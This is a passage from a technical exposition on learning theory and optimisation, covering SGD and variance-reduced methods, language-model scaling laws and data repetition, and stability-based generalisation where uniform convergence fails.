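Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014) show in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* that the estimation error of the exact minimiser approaches ν/(2n) as n grows, with ν measured at the minimum of the expected risk. Their result assumes that the loss is smooth and convex and that the expected risk has positive curvature at its minimum. For large n the rate is therefore 1/n, as with α = 1, and 50·d examples would be enough in the numerical example. A rate of 1/√n can still describe samples too small for this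 limit to apply. When n is large, however, the assumptions do not support an advantage for SGD as large as 210-fold.

SGD also needs a suitable step size, and the best one depends on λ_min, which is usually unknown. In the recursion for m_t, a step size four times too small gives a = ¼ in the flattest direction. The squared distance then shrinks as 1/√t instead of 1/t, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. If the step size is too large, the first steps can overshoot far. For the Reuters experiments with the hinge loss, Bottou and Bousquet used 1/(λ(t + t₀)). The penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λ, and the offset t₀ limits the size of the first steps.

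The analysis counts operations, but some operations are easier to run in parallel than others. A GPU can compute the gradients of many examples at once, so in practice each step often averages the gradients of a batch of b examples. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) chooses b with a balancing argument like that of Bottou and Bousquet. For a total of T processed examples, its bound is a sum of three terms proportional to b/(ηT), 1/√b and η. The bound is smallest when b grows as √T and the step size η shrinks as T^(−1/4). With sixteen times as many examples, the best batch is four times as large, the best step size is half as large, and the bound is halved. If the number of steps is fixed instead, a larger batch always lowers the bound.

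The ranking also assumes a fixed model class F and a convex risk with a single minimum. Bottou and Bousquet keep F fixed because they saw no meaningful way to treat its choice without also discussing feature selection. Later work on language models, however, chooses the model size together with the amount of data. The assumption about the risk excludes neural networks.

### Reducing the noise

SGD must shrink its steps because the gradients of single examples stay noisy even at the minimum. Variance-reduced methods remove this noise as they approach it. The best-known one, stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG), works in cycles. At the start of a cycle it stores the current weights as a reference point w̃ and computes the full gradient there, g̃. It then takes m steps of the form

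w_{k+1} = w_k − η·[∇ℓ_i(w_k) − ∇ℓ_i(w̃) + g̃],

with a random example i each time. The last two terms in the bracket cancel on average, so the average step is the same as that of GD. As w_k and w̃ both approach the minimum, the first two terms become nearly equal for every example and g̃ goes to zero. The noise disappears, and η can stay constant.

Let L be the largest curvature of any single example's loss, and let κ = L/λ_min. By the convergence formula in *Stop Wasting My Gradients*, each SVRG cycle with a step size of 1/(10L) and m = 50κ steps at least halves the expected distance from the minimum risk. A cycle computes n gradients at the reference point and two for each of the m steps, or n + 100κ in total. SVRG therefore needs on the order of (n + κ)·ln(1/ρ) gradients to reach ρ, compared with nκ·ln(1/ρ) for GD. With the 781,265 Reuters stories and κ = 10,000 for both methods, halving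 the distance takes GD about 2.7 billion gradients and SVRG about 1.8 million.

A related method, SAGA, stores the most recent gradient of every example instead of working in cycles, and uses the average of the stored gradients in place of g̃. It computes only one new gradient per step but needs a lot of memory, since n gradients have nd entries. For a linear classifier, each gradient of the loss is a single number times the story vector, so storing one number per story is enough.

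*Stop Wasting My Gradients* adds SVRG to Bottou and Bousquet's table, with a time of

(d²/ε^(1/α))·ln²(1/ε) + κd·ln(1/ε)

to reach an excess error of ε. Condition number and number of examples now add up instead of multiplying, and ν does not appear. In the numerical example, SVRG takes about 2,100 units when α = 1, whether κ is 10 or 100. That is less than either GD or SGD. When α = ½ it takes about 212,000 units, ten times less than GD with κ = 10 but 21 times more than SGD. Since SVRG goes through all n examples in every cycle, it is slow when the statistical rate calls for a very large n.

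SVRG's advantage is greatest when κ grows in proportion to n, as it can if the penalty λ is set to 1/n. SVRG then still takes time (d²/ε^(1/α))·ln²(1/ε). For SGD, substituting κ = n into dνκ²/ε gives (d³ν/ε^(1 + 2/α))·ln²(1/ε). The paper's table omits the factor 1/ε^(2/α), which makes SGD look much faster in this case than the paper's formula implies.

SVRG is slower than SGD early in training, when the test error typically falls most, because it computes additional gradients. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* therefore also tests a version that estimates g̃ from a small batch at first and doubles the batch size every cycle. This version had a lower test error than standard SVRG, most clearly on the largest of the nine data sets.

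With enough data, a single pass can match exact minimisation. Second-order SGD on n fresh examples ends about ν/(2n) above the best expected risk in the class, the same limit as the exact minimiser. According to Bottou, averaging the successive weight vectors of ordinary SGD also achieves the best possible limit after one pass, without the d² operations per step that second-order SGD needs. Frostig and colleagues note that the classical theory of averaging doesn't specify how many examples this takes.

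Their own method is a version of SVRG that computes g̃ from fresh batches of increasing size. It has a finite-sample guarantee, but the constants are very large. For least squares with the smallest settings the theorem allows, the guarantee requires at least 43 million times κ examples, and its leading term is 5.4 times the error of the exact minimiser. Larger settings bring that factor close to 1 but require many more examples.

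### How more data can shorten training

Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, asked whether extra training examples can reduce the time needed to reach a given expected risk. Extra examples need not increase that time. If a thousand examples give an error of 5% in an hour, someone with ten thousand can ignore nine thousand of them and get the same result in the same time. Analyses of optimisation usually conclude that a larger training set takes longer to process, which Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro considered the wrong comparison when the goal is a certain expected risk.

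They analysed linear support vector machines with the penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖². Their bound compares the trained classifier with any fixed classifier w₀ that has a low expected hinge loss:

expected loss ≤ loss of w₀ + 2ρ + (λ/2)·‖w₀‖² + O(1/(λn)).

All three added terms must be of order ε, which requires ρ = ε, λ = ε/‖w₀‖² and n = ‖w₀‖²/ε², up to constants. The SGD program PEGASOS reaches ρ in a time of about d/(λρ), so it needs d‖w₀‖²/ε². SVMLight and SVMPerf both need d‖w₀‖⁴/ε⁴. Bottou and Bousquet rank the methods in the same order, but they assume a fixed λ_min, which this analysis does not. SGD's time grows as 1/ε² here instead of 1/ε because a smaller ε requires a smaller penalty λ, which makes the minimum flatter.

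With a limited training set, PEGASOS has to make up for a larger estimation error by optimising more exactly. Let n₀ be the smallest number of examples with which the target is achievable at all. The formula of Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro then amounts to

T = T_∞ / (1 − √(n₀/n))²,

where T_∞ is the time needed with unlimited data. With 10% more examples than the minimum, training takes about 460 times as long as T_∞. With twice the minimum it takes 12 times as long, and with four times the minimum only 4 times. The exact factors mean little, because they depend on how the bound combines its terms. A slightly tighter combination gives T_∞/(1 − n₀/n), which is only twice T_∞ at n = 2n₀.

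The effect also appeared in experiments on the Reuters task and on CoverType, a data set with 581,012 examples and 54 features. Close to the minimum data size, 10–20% more data cut the number of PEGASOS steps to about a fifth. On CoverType, four times as much data reduced the time roughly tenfold. For each size, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro chose the λ that worked best on the test set, which they admit is "slightly cheating". A user who also had to find λ would need more time.

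Methods that process every example at each step benefit much less from extra training examples. According to the bound for SVMPerf, training time falls until n = 4n₀ and then rises. SVMLight took 1,371 seconds (about 23 minutes) to reach a test error of 5.25% on the Reuters task with 330,000 stories, and 4.4 hours with 700,000.

If one pass were enough to match the exact minimiser, data beyond n₀ would not shorten training further. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro knew of no efficient one-pass method for support vector machines. Hazan, Koren and Srebro (2011) later gave a method that learns a linear support vector machine in less time than it takes to read the required training set. It updates the classifier much as SGD does, but also keeps an importance weight for each example and adjusts these weights by random updates.

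## Choosing model size and data together in language-model training

Bottou and Bousquet held the model class fixed, so their ranking of methods doesn't indicate how large a model to train. Developers of large language models must choose the size before a training run that they can usually afford only once. They rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many small training runs and then extrapolated to a large one.

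A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. In this section, N is the number of parameters, written d until now, and D is the number of training tokens, which replaces n.

### Matching the terms to the errors

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

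L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

to the final losses. Their appendix bases it on a decomposition much like that of Bottou and Bousquet. Let f∗ be the best predictor of all, f_N the best network with N parameters, and f̄ the network that one pass over D tokens produces. Then

E(f̄) = E(f∗) + [E(f_N) − E(f∗)] + [E(f̄) − E(f_N)].

The constant E stands for E(f∗), the loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the excess error. A/N^a is the approximation error, and B/D^b is the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors.

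The decomposition does not determine the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a to be about ½, based on a result for two-layer networks, and took ½ as the best possible value of b, based on the theory of stochastic gradient methods. They left N out of the last term because that theory gives rates that don't depend on the number of parameters. They measured 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

### The best split of a computing budget

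Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. Predicting each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. The total is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, as it is for one-pass SGD on a linear classifier.

With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger must make do with about 1% fewer tokens. The term A/N^a then falls by a% of its value and B/D^b rises by b% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

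a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives

N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a+b)).

If a and b are equal, N and D both grow as √C.

For a worked example we can use the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained by fitting the formula again to part of the same data:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

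For C = 5.76 × 10^23, the compute budget of DeepMind's model Gopher, G is 0.12 and the best split is 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The table compares this split with Gopher and with a much smaller model that uses the same budget.

| | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
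| Best split | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| Small model | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 0.173 | 0.034 | 2.025 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, although it is a quarter of the size.

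The differences in loss look small because most of the loss is the constant E, which training cannot remove. The remaining loss above E is 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for the best split between model size and data. With ten times the computing power, the loss above E falls by about a third.

The best split between model size and data minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so developers often train smaller models on far more data per parameter than this split recommends. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

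### How the estimates have changed

An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that a tenfold increase in compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group using the same step-size schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

The 2022 fit also has problems. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. The two that did not use the formula gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the formula with their constants gives 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, or about 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the formula's ratio at about 70. To find out why it differed from the other two estimates, they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions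 and colours of the dots in a published chart.

The cause was an optimisation error in the fit. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the objective so small that the optimiser stopped too early. Stopping early also made the confidence interval so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. Re-fitting brings the formula back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

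Newer fits to other training runs give somewhat different exponents. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted the same formula to a published collection of runs called Farseer and to a set of their own:

| Fit | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 |
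| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the true value of both exponents is ⅓. The ratio of tokens to parameters would then be (B/A)³, which depends only on the coefficients, and the removable loss would fall as C^(−1/6).

Videau and colleagues doubt the formula more than the exponents. If the loss is a sum of one function of N and another of D, the benefit of an additional token can't depend on the size of the model. In their measurements it does: larger models gain more from additional data. An estimation error that grows with N/D would have this effect. They propose

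L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

which is the old formula when k = 1. The fitted k is between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main collections, but between 0.77 and 0.90 on the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of runs on computer code. For their own largest runs, well outside the range of the fit, the new formula reduces the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The best split between model size and data depends on which formula is used. On the Farseer data, at ten times the measured scale, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of about ten. The new formula implies that the best ratio falls with scale on the Farseer runs but rises with scale on the authors' own runs, so 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb only for a limited range of scales.

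The fitting method also matters. A common method trains models of several sizes at each budget and fits a parabola to their losses. Czech, Xu and colleagues found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that this gives a biased answer even on noiseless data. On published Llama 3 data, the resulting misallocation is equivalent to 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Fitting the full formula largely avoids the bias, but according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), only if the runs cover enough different ratios of tokens to parameters. If N and D always grow together, their effects can't be separated.

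### What does not carry over from the 2007 analysis

Bottou and Bousquet separated estimation error from optimisation error by using the exact empirical risk minimiser as the reference point. Training for one pass over the text never comes near that minimiser, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Each additional token provides both a new example and material for another gradient step, so the term B/D^b combines the error from too few examples with the error from too few steps, and the tolerance ρ can no longer be chosen separately.

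The exponents a and b are measured, not derived from VC dimension or any other measure of complexity. Parameter-counting bounds cannot explain them. Those bounds depend almost entirely on the number of examples per parameter, so they hardly change when N and D both double, whereas the data term in the re-fitted law falls by 22%. Existing guarantees for language models use other properties of the model and its training.

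### Deriving a scaling law for a linear model

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved a law of this form for a simple model. The input x is Gaussian and has infinitely many independent directions, with variance i^(−s) in direction i, for some s > 1. The label is w∗·x plus noise of variance σ², and the true weights in w∗ are random, with the same average size in every direction. The learner sees only N random combinations of the entries of x. It fits one weight to each by one-pass SGD on D examples, with the squared loss and a step size that halves at regular intervals. Up to logarithms, the expected risk is

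σ² + Θ(1/N^(s−1)) + Θ(1/D^((s−1)/s)).

A rough count gives both exponents. A model with N parameters can capture about N directions. The remaining directions contribute the sum of i^(−s) over i > N to the error, which is of order N^(1−s). After D steps, SGD has learned only the directions whose variance exceeds about 1/D, which are the first D^(1/s) directions. The rest contribute about (D^(1/s))^(1−s), which is the data term.

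Classical theory would add a noise term that grows with the number of parameters. Here that term is of order min(N, D^(1/s))/D, because directions that SGD has had no time to learn pick up little noise. Lin and colleagues describe it as strictly smaller than the other terms, but by their formula it can be of the same order as the data term. It is never larger, so it changes only the constant B. The additional parameters therefore don't make a larger model worse as long as training stops after one pass.

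In simulations with s = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 and 0.34, close to the predicted 0.50 and 0.33. Under the best split, N grows as C^(1/(s+1)) and D as C^(s/(s+1)), up to logarithmic factors, so data should grow faster than the model.

The exponents depend on the assumed power law for the variances. According to *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), which extends the theory to mixtures of data sources, studies of natural images and text consistently find such power laws. But the theory doesn't reproduce the exponents measured for language models. In a more general version, direction i contributes i^(−r) to the signal. This gives a = r − 1, while b is the smaller of (r − 1)/s and (r − 1)/r if the step size is well tuned and r is less than s + 1. Hence b can be at most a/(1 + a). For a = 0.35 this limit is 0.26, well below the re-fit's value of 0.37, and b exceeds the limit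 in all four fits in the table above.

Later work changed the training method. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) studies a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) allows repeated passes over the same examples. If r < s, up to about D^(s/r − 1) passes are as good as fresh data, and the data exponent improves from (r − 1)/s to (r − 1)/r. With s = 2, r = 1.5 and a million examples, ignoring constants, about 100 passes are useful and reduce the data term from 0.032 to 0.010.

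Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, asked how many times larger a fresh dataset must be for one pass over it to match K passes over a dataset of size D. For linear regression with positive curvature in every direction and a constant step size, the factor is about K when K is well below ln D, and levels off at a multiple of ln D for larger K. The logarithm comes from the constant step size. With a shrinking step size, the factor is at most of the order of the condition number κ, however large D is.

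### Repeating scarce text

Even Chinchilla's training repeated some text: it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. How much such repetition is worth became a practical question as developers began to run short of good text. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed that K passes over U unique tokens are worth

U·[1 + R∗·(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R∗))]

fresh tokens, with R∗ about 15.4. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes over fresh data, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

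Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that another pass over the data can do harm, which this formula rules out. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a penalty P·(K − 1)·N/U, so repetition does more harm with a larger model or a smaller collection of text.

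They then trained the configurations that three scaling laws gave for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

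This is a stronger test than a good fit to existing runs, because the last configuration has more than twice as many parameters as any model used to fit the law.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. With 500 million unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they studied, using more compute than this makes the model worse.

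The two groups disagree about how to use a growing budget. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, it should eventually go to larger models and fewer passes, whereas under Chai and Xiong's, model size and the number of passes should grow together until the loss stops improving. But in separate experiments with the data fixed at one billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

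### Unlimited computing, limited text

Much of the damage from repeating training text depends on the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go when text is limited but computing isn't. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over that text raised the loss on new text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

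The first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so acts as regularisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay, step size and number of passes all tuned, the loss fell steadily with model size and followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions. The second remedy was to train several models independently and average their outputs. Kim and colleagues compared the recipes by the loss that each would approach with unlimited computing:

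| Recipe | Limiting loss | Text needed by the standard recipe to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned regularisation, ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ever more and larger models, averaged | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The limits for the last two recipes are extrapolated from four model sizes, and the last one required two extrapolations. Kim and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which matched the standard recipe given 3.75 times as much text. The advantage persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Chinchilla used. The final model does not have to be large. They trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

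This is a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense, since only data is scarce. When Kim and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited text as well, the loss levelled off at about 1.9. The loss that remains with 200 million tokens is 3.17, so about 1.3 of it is due to the shortage of text.

Other changes to training bring smaller gains. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cuts their repetition penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines strong weight decay with random masking of the input, and estimates that the benefit is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text.

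### Which budget is tighter in 2026

Lovelace and colleagues state that data, not compute, is the bottleneck. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

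For the largest general-purpose models, however, the stock does not seem to be the tighter limit yet. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, and Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. For 10^27 operations, the re-fitted law gives a best split of 3.3 trillion parameters and about 50 trillion tokens, a sixth of the estimated stock. Qwen3 had already used 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If training budgets keep growing fivefold a year, the best split would need the whole stock in a little over two years.

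This calculation extrapolates the law far beyond the training runs used to fit it, and it assumes that all the operations are spent on one pass over the text. Training smaller models for longer would exhaust the available text at a smaller compute budget. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 10^27 operations would require about 180 trillion tokens. At LLaMA-3 8B's ratio, they would require about 560 trillion, which is more text than exists.

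Data already limits training more than computing power does in areas where good text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues give the examples of mathematics, code and languages with little written material, where datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the computing budget could use. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese, a less obvious example, makes up only 1.3% of global web content, and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

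## Learnable problems in which uniform convergence fails

In binary classification, a hypothesis class is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds for it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009) that this equivalence does not hold for learning in general. They constructed problems where the training loss is far from the expected loss for some parameter settings, and where minimising the training loss exactly can select one of those settings. One pass of SGD still solves these problems.

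The problems belong to stochastic convex optimisation. Training chooses a vector w with d entries and length at most R. Each example z, which need not have a label, determines a loss ℓ(w, z) that is convex in w and has slope at most L. The expected risk E(w) and the empirical risk E_n(w) are averages of this loss, as before. The vector w∗ minimises E(w) among vectors of length at most R. Excess error is measured relative to w∗, so the approximation error is zero and the excess error is the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. In the examples below, R is 1 and L is 1 or very close to 1.

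### A loss with hidden coordinates

Imagine a questionnaire with d questions, of which each respondent answers a random half. The task is to find the vector w that is closest, on average, to people's answers. The loss on one respondent is the distance between w and the answers x, counting only the questions that this person answered:

ℓ(w, z) = √( sum of (w_i − x_i)² over the answered questions i ).

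Suppose every answer is 0, but the learner doesn't know this in advance. The loss on a respondent is then the length of the part of w that the respondent's answers cover, so the zero vector has a loss of 0 on every respondent.

With 5,000 questions and ten respondents, the chance that all ten skip a given question is 1/1,024. The expected number of such questions is about five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Let w have a 1 on one of these questions and a 0 everywhere else. Its training loss is zero, so it is an empirical risk minimiser. But half of all new respondents will answer that question, and the loss on each of them is 1, so the expected loss is ½. Spreading the same length evenly over five skipped questions raises the expected loss to 0.68.

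The generalisation gap of this w is ½, so uniform convergence fails. With n respondents, 2^n questions are enough for a 63% chance that all the respondents skip the same question. With infinitely many questions, there is always one that nobody in the training set answered, however large n is.

### Making the bad minimiser unique

The zero vector also has a training loss of zero, so an ERM that happened to prefer short vectors would succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed this escape by adding a small term to the loss:

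0.01 · [ (w₁ − 1)²/2 + (w₂ − 1)²/4 + (w₃ − 1)²/8 + … ].

This term pulls every entry of w slightly towards 1. It also makes the loss strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser.

If nobody answered question j, only the new term depends on w_j. Without the limit on length, the minimiser would therefore have w_j = 1 and a length of at least 1. By convexity, the minimiser within the ball lies on the boundary, with a length of exactly 1. On a new respondent, the squared length of the answered part of this vector is ½ on average. The length of that part is at most 1, so it is at least as large as its square, and the expected loss is at least ½. The zero vector has an expected loss of at most 0.01, so the exact minimiser has an estimation error of at least 0.49.

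However, the two vectors have almost the same training loss. If the first question that all ten respondents skipped is number 700, the zero vector's training loss is about 2 × 10^(−213) above the minimum, a difference too small for any practical optimiser to detect.

### One-pass SGD works in any dimension

SGD starts at w₁ = 0 and uses each example once. If a step leaves the ball, SGD moves to the nearest point inside it, which never increases the distance to w∗. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on example z_k at w_k. Expanding the squared distance after one step gives

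‖w_{k+1} − w∗‖² ≤ ‖w_k − w∗‖² − 2η·g_k·(w_k − w∗) + η²L².

Because the loss is convex, g_k·(w_k − w∗) is at least ℓ(w_k, z_k) − ℓ(w∗, z_k). Adding up the inequalities for all n steps cancels the intermediate distances. The initial distance is at most R, so

average over k of [ℓ(w_k, z_k) − ℓ(w∗, z_k)] ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = R/(L√n), where it equals LR/√n. The argument so far uses no probability, so the inequality holds even if an adversary picks the examples.

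Randomness comes in only to turn this into a statement about new examples. SGD computes w_k before it sees z_k, so z_k is a fresh example for w_k, and the average of ℓ(w_k, z_k) over random training sets equals the average of E(w_k). Let w̄ be the average of w₁, …, wₙ. By convexity, E(w̄) is at most the average of the E(w_k), and therefore

average of E(w̄) − E(w∗) ≤ LR/√n.

The bound does not depend on the dimension d. With R = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the excess error is at most 0.01 on average, whether the questionnaire has ten questions or infinitely many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also quote a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, which is larger only by a factor of order √(ln(1/δ)).

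Unlike uniform convergence, this guarantee covers only the vector that SGD returns, not any other vector with a low training loss.

### Uniform stability

Learning can also succeed without uniform convergence when the trained model depends little on any single example. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Rogers and Wagner used it to analyse nearest-neighbour classification, which has infinite VC dimension. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) turned it into a general method.

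A training algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss on any example by more than β. Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing an example instead. Replacing an example is the same as removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with stability β under their definition has stability at most 2β under the one used here.

Uniform stability limits the average generalisation gap. Let A(S) be the model that the algorithm returns for the training set S, and let S′ be the same set with example z_i replaced by a fresh example from P. The average training loss on example i is the average of ℓ(A(S), z_i). In S′, the example z_i no longer plays a part, so it is a new example for A(S′), and the average of ℓ(A(S′), z_i) is the average expected risk. The two losses differ by at most β. Averaging over i gives

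average of E(A(S)) − E_n(A(S)) ≤ β.

The proof never mentions the model class, so its size doesn't matter.

Exact ERM on the questionnaire is not stable. One more respondent may answer the question on which the minimiser has its largest weight, and the minimiser then moves to a different question. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a stable algorithm has to depart significantly from ERM, and that uniform stability is useless for the 0–1 loss, where β can only be 0 or 1. They apply it to a ramp loss instead.

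### Stability through regularisation

Regularised ERM minimises Φ(w) = E_n(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖². The penalty makes Φ strongly convex, so at distance r from its minimiser, Φ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)·r².

Let u be the minimiser for the training set S, and let v be the minimiser for S′, whose objective is Φ′. Strong convexity gives two inequalities:

Φ(v) − Φ(u) ≥ (λ/2)·‖u − v‖² and Φ′(u) − Φ′(v) ≥ (λ/2)·‖u − v‖².

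When we add them, the penalties and all the losses on shared examples cancel on the left. What remains is the difference between the losses of u and v on the old example and on its replacement, divided by n. That is at most (2L/n)·‖u − v‖, so

λ·‖u − v‖² ≤ (2L/n)·‖u − v‖.

Hence ‖u − v‖ is at most 2L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most β = 2L²/(λn).

A larger penalty makes training more stable but also moves the solution further from the minimum of the empirical risk. Since u minimises Φ, its empirical risk is at most E_n(w∗) + λR²/2. Combining this with the stability bound gives

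average of E(u) − E(w∗) ≤ λR²/2 + 2L²/(λn).

The bound is smallest at λ = 2L/(R√n), where it equals 2LR/√n, twice the guarantee for SGD. On the questionnaire, the penalty far outweighs the tiny pull towards 1, so the entries for skipped questions stay very close to zero.

The same calculation gives a usable bound for the Reuters classifier trained with the hinge loss and λ = 10⁻⁴. If every story vector has length 1, then β is at most 0.026. The training objective was 0.2275, so if that value is typical, the expected hinge loss is at most about 0.25 on average. The error rate can't exceed the hinge loss, so it is also at most about 25%. This bound is far above the measured 6% but well below the 68% that the VC bound gives for a classifier with no training errors.

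This is only a bound on the average over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound with 95% confidence exceeds 55 for the same classifier, because it contains a term of order 1/(λ√n). Later work removed most of this penalty for confidence. For losses that are themselves strongly convex, *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) quotes a bound by Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy on the excess error of a ρ-approximate minimiser. Up to a constant, it is

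ρ + ( L²/(λn) + L·√(ρ/λ) )·ln n·ln(1/δ).

### What a penalty does that a size limit cannot

Stability doesn't restore uniform convergence. Even with the penalty, the vector with a 1 on a skipped question has an expected loss ½ above its training loss. Uniform convergence also fails close to the optimum, since an entry of t on that question gives a gap of t/2 for any t between 0 and 1.

Bottou and Bousquet treated a penalty as interchangeable with a limit on the size of the predictor. According to *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010), the two are not interchangeable in this problem. Suppose we limit the length of w to r and minimise the empirical risk. If every answer is 0, a bad minimiser of length r has an expected loss of r/2. If everyone's true answer is 1 to the first question and 0 to the rest, the limit keeps w at least 1 −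 r away from the vector of true answers, so the expected loss is at least (1 − r)/2. Whatever r we choose in advance, the excess error can reach ¼ in one of the two cases. A penalty with λ = 2/√n works in both.

The optimisation also has to be much more exact than Bottou and Bousquet's rule of ρ = ε suggests. Suppose that λ = 0.02, the best value for 10,000 examples, that all answers equal 0, and that there are enough questions that at least one was skipped by everyone. An entry of t on that question raises the penalised training objective by λt²/2 and the expected loss by t/2. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore permits t = 1, with an excess error of ½. Keeping the excess error below 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.000004. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) uses a similar loss to show that the tolerance must in general shrink with the square of the target error. For linear predictors,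 uniform convergence allows the tolerance to shrink in proportion to the target error.

In the 2010 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that stability characterises learnability beyond convex problems. If a problem with bounded losses is learnable, it can be learned by a stable algorithm whose empirical risk approaches the minimum as n grows.

### How many parameters it takes for ERM to fail

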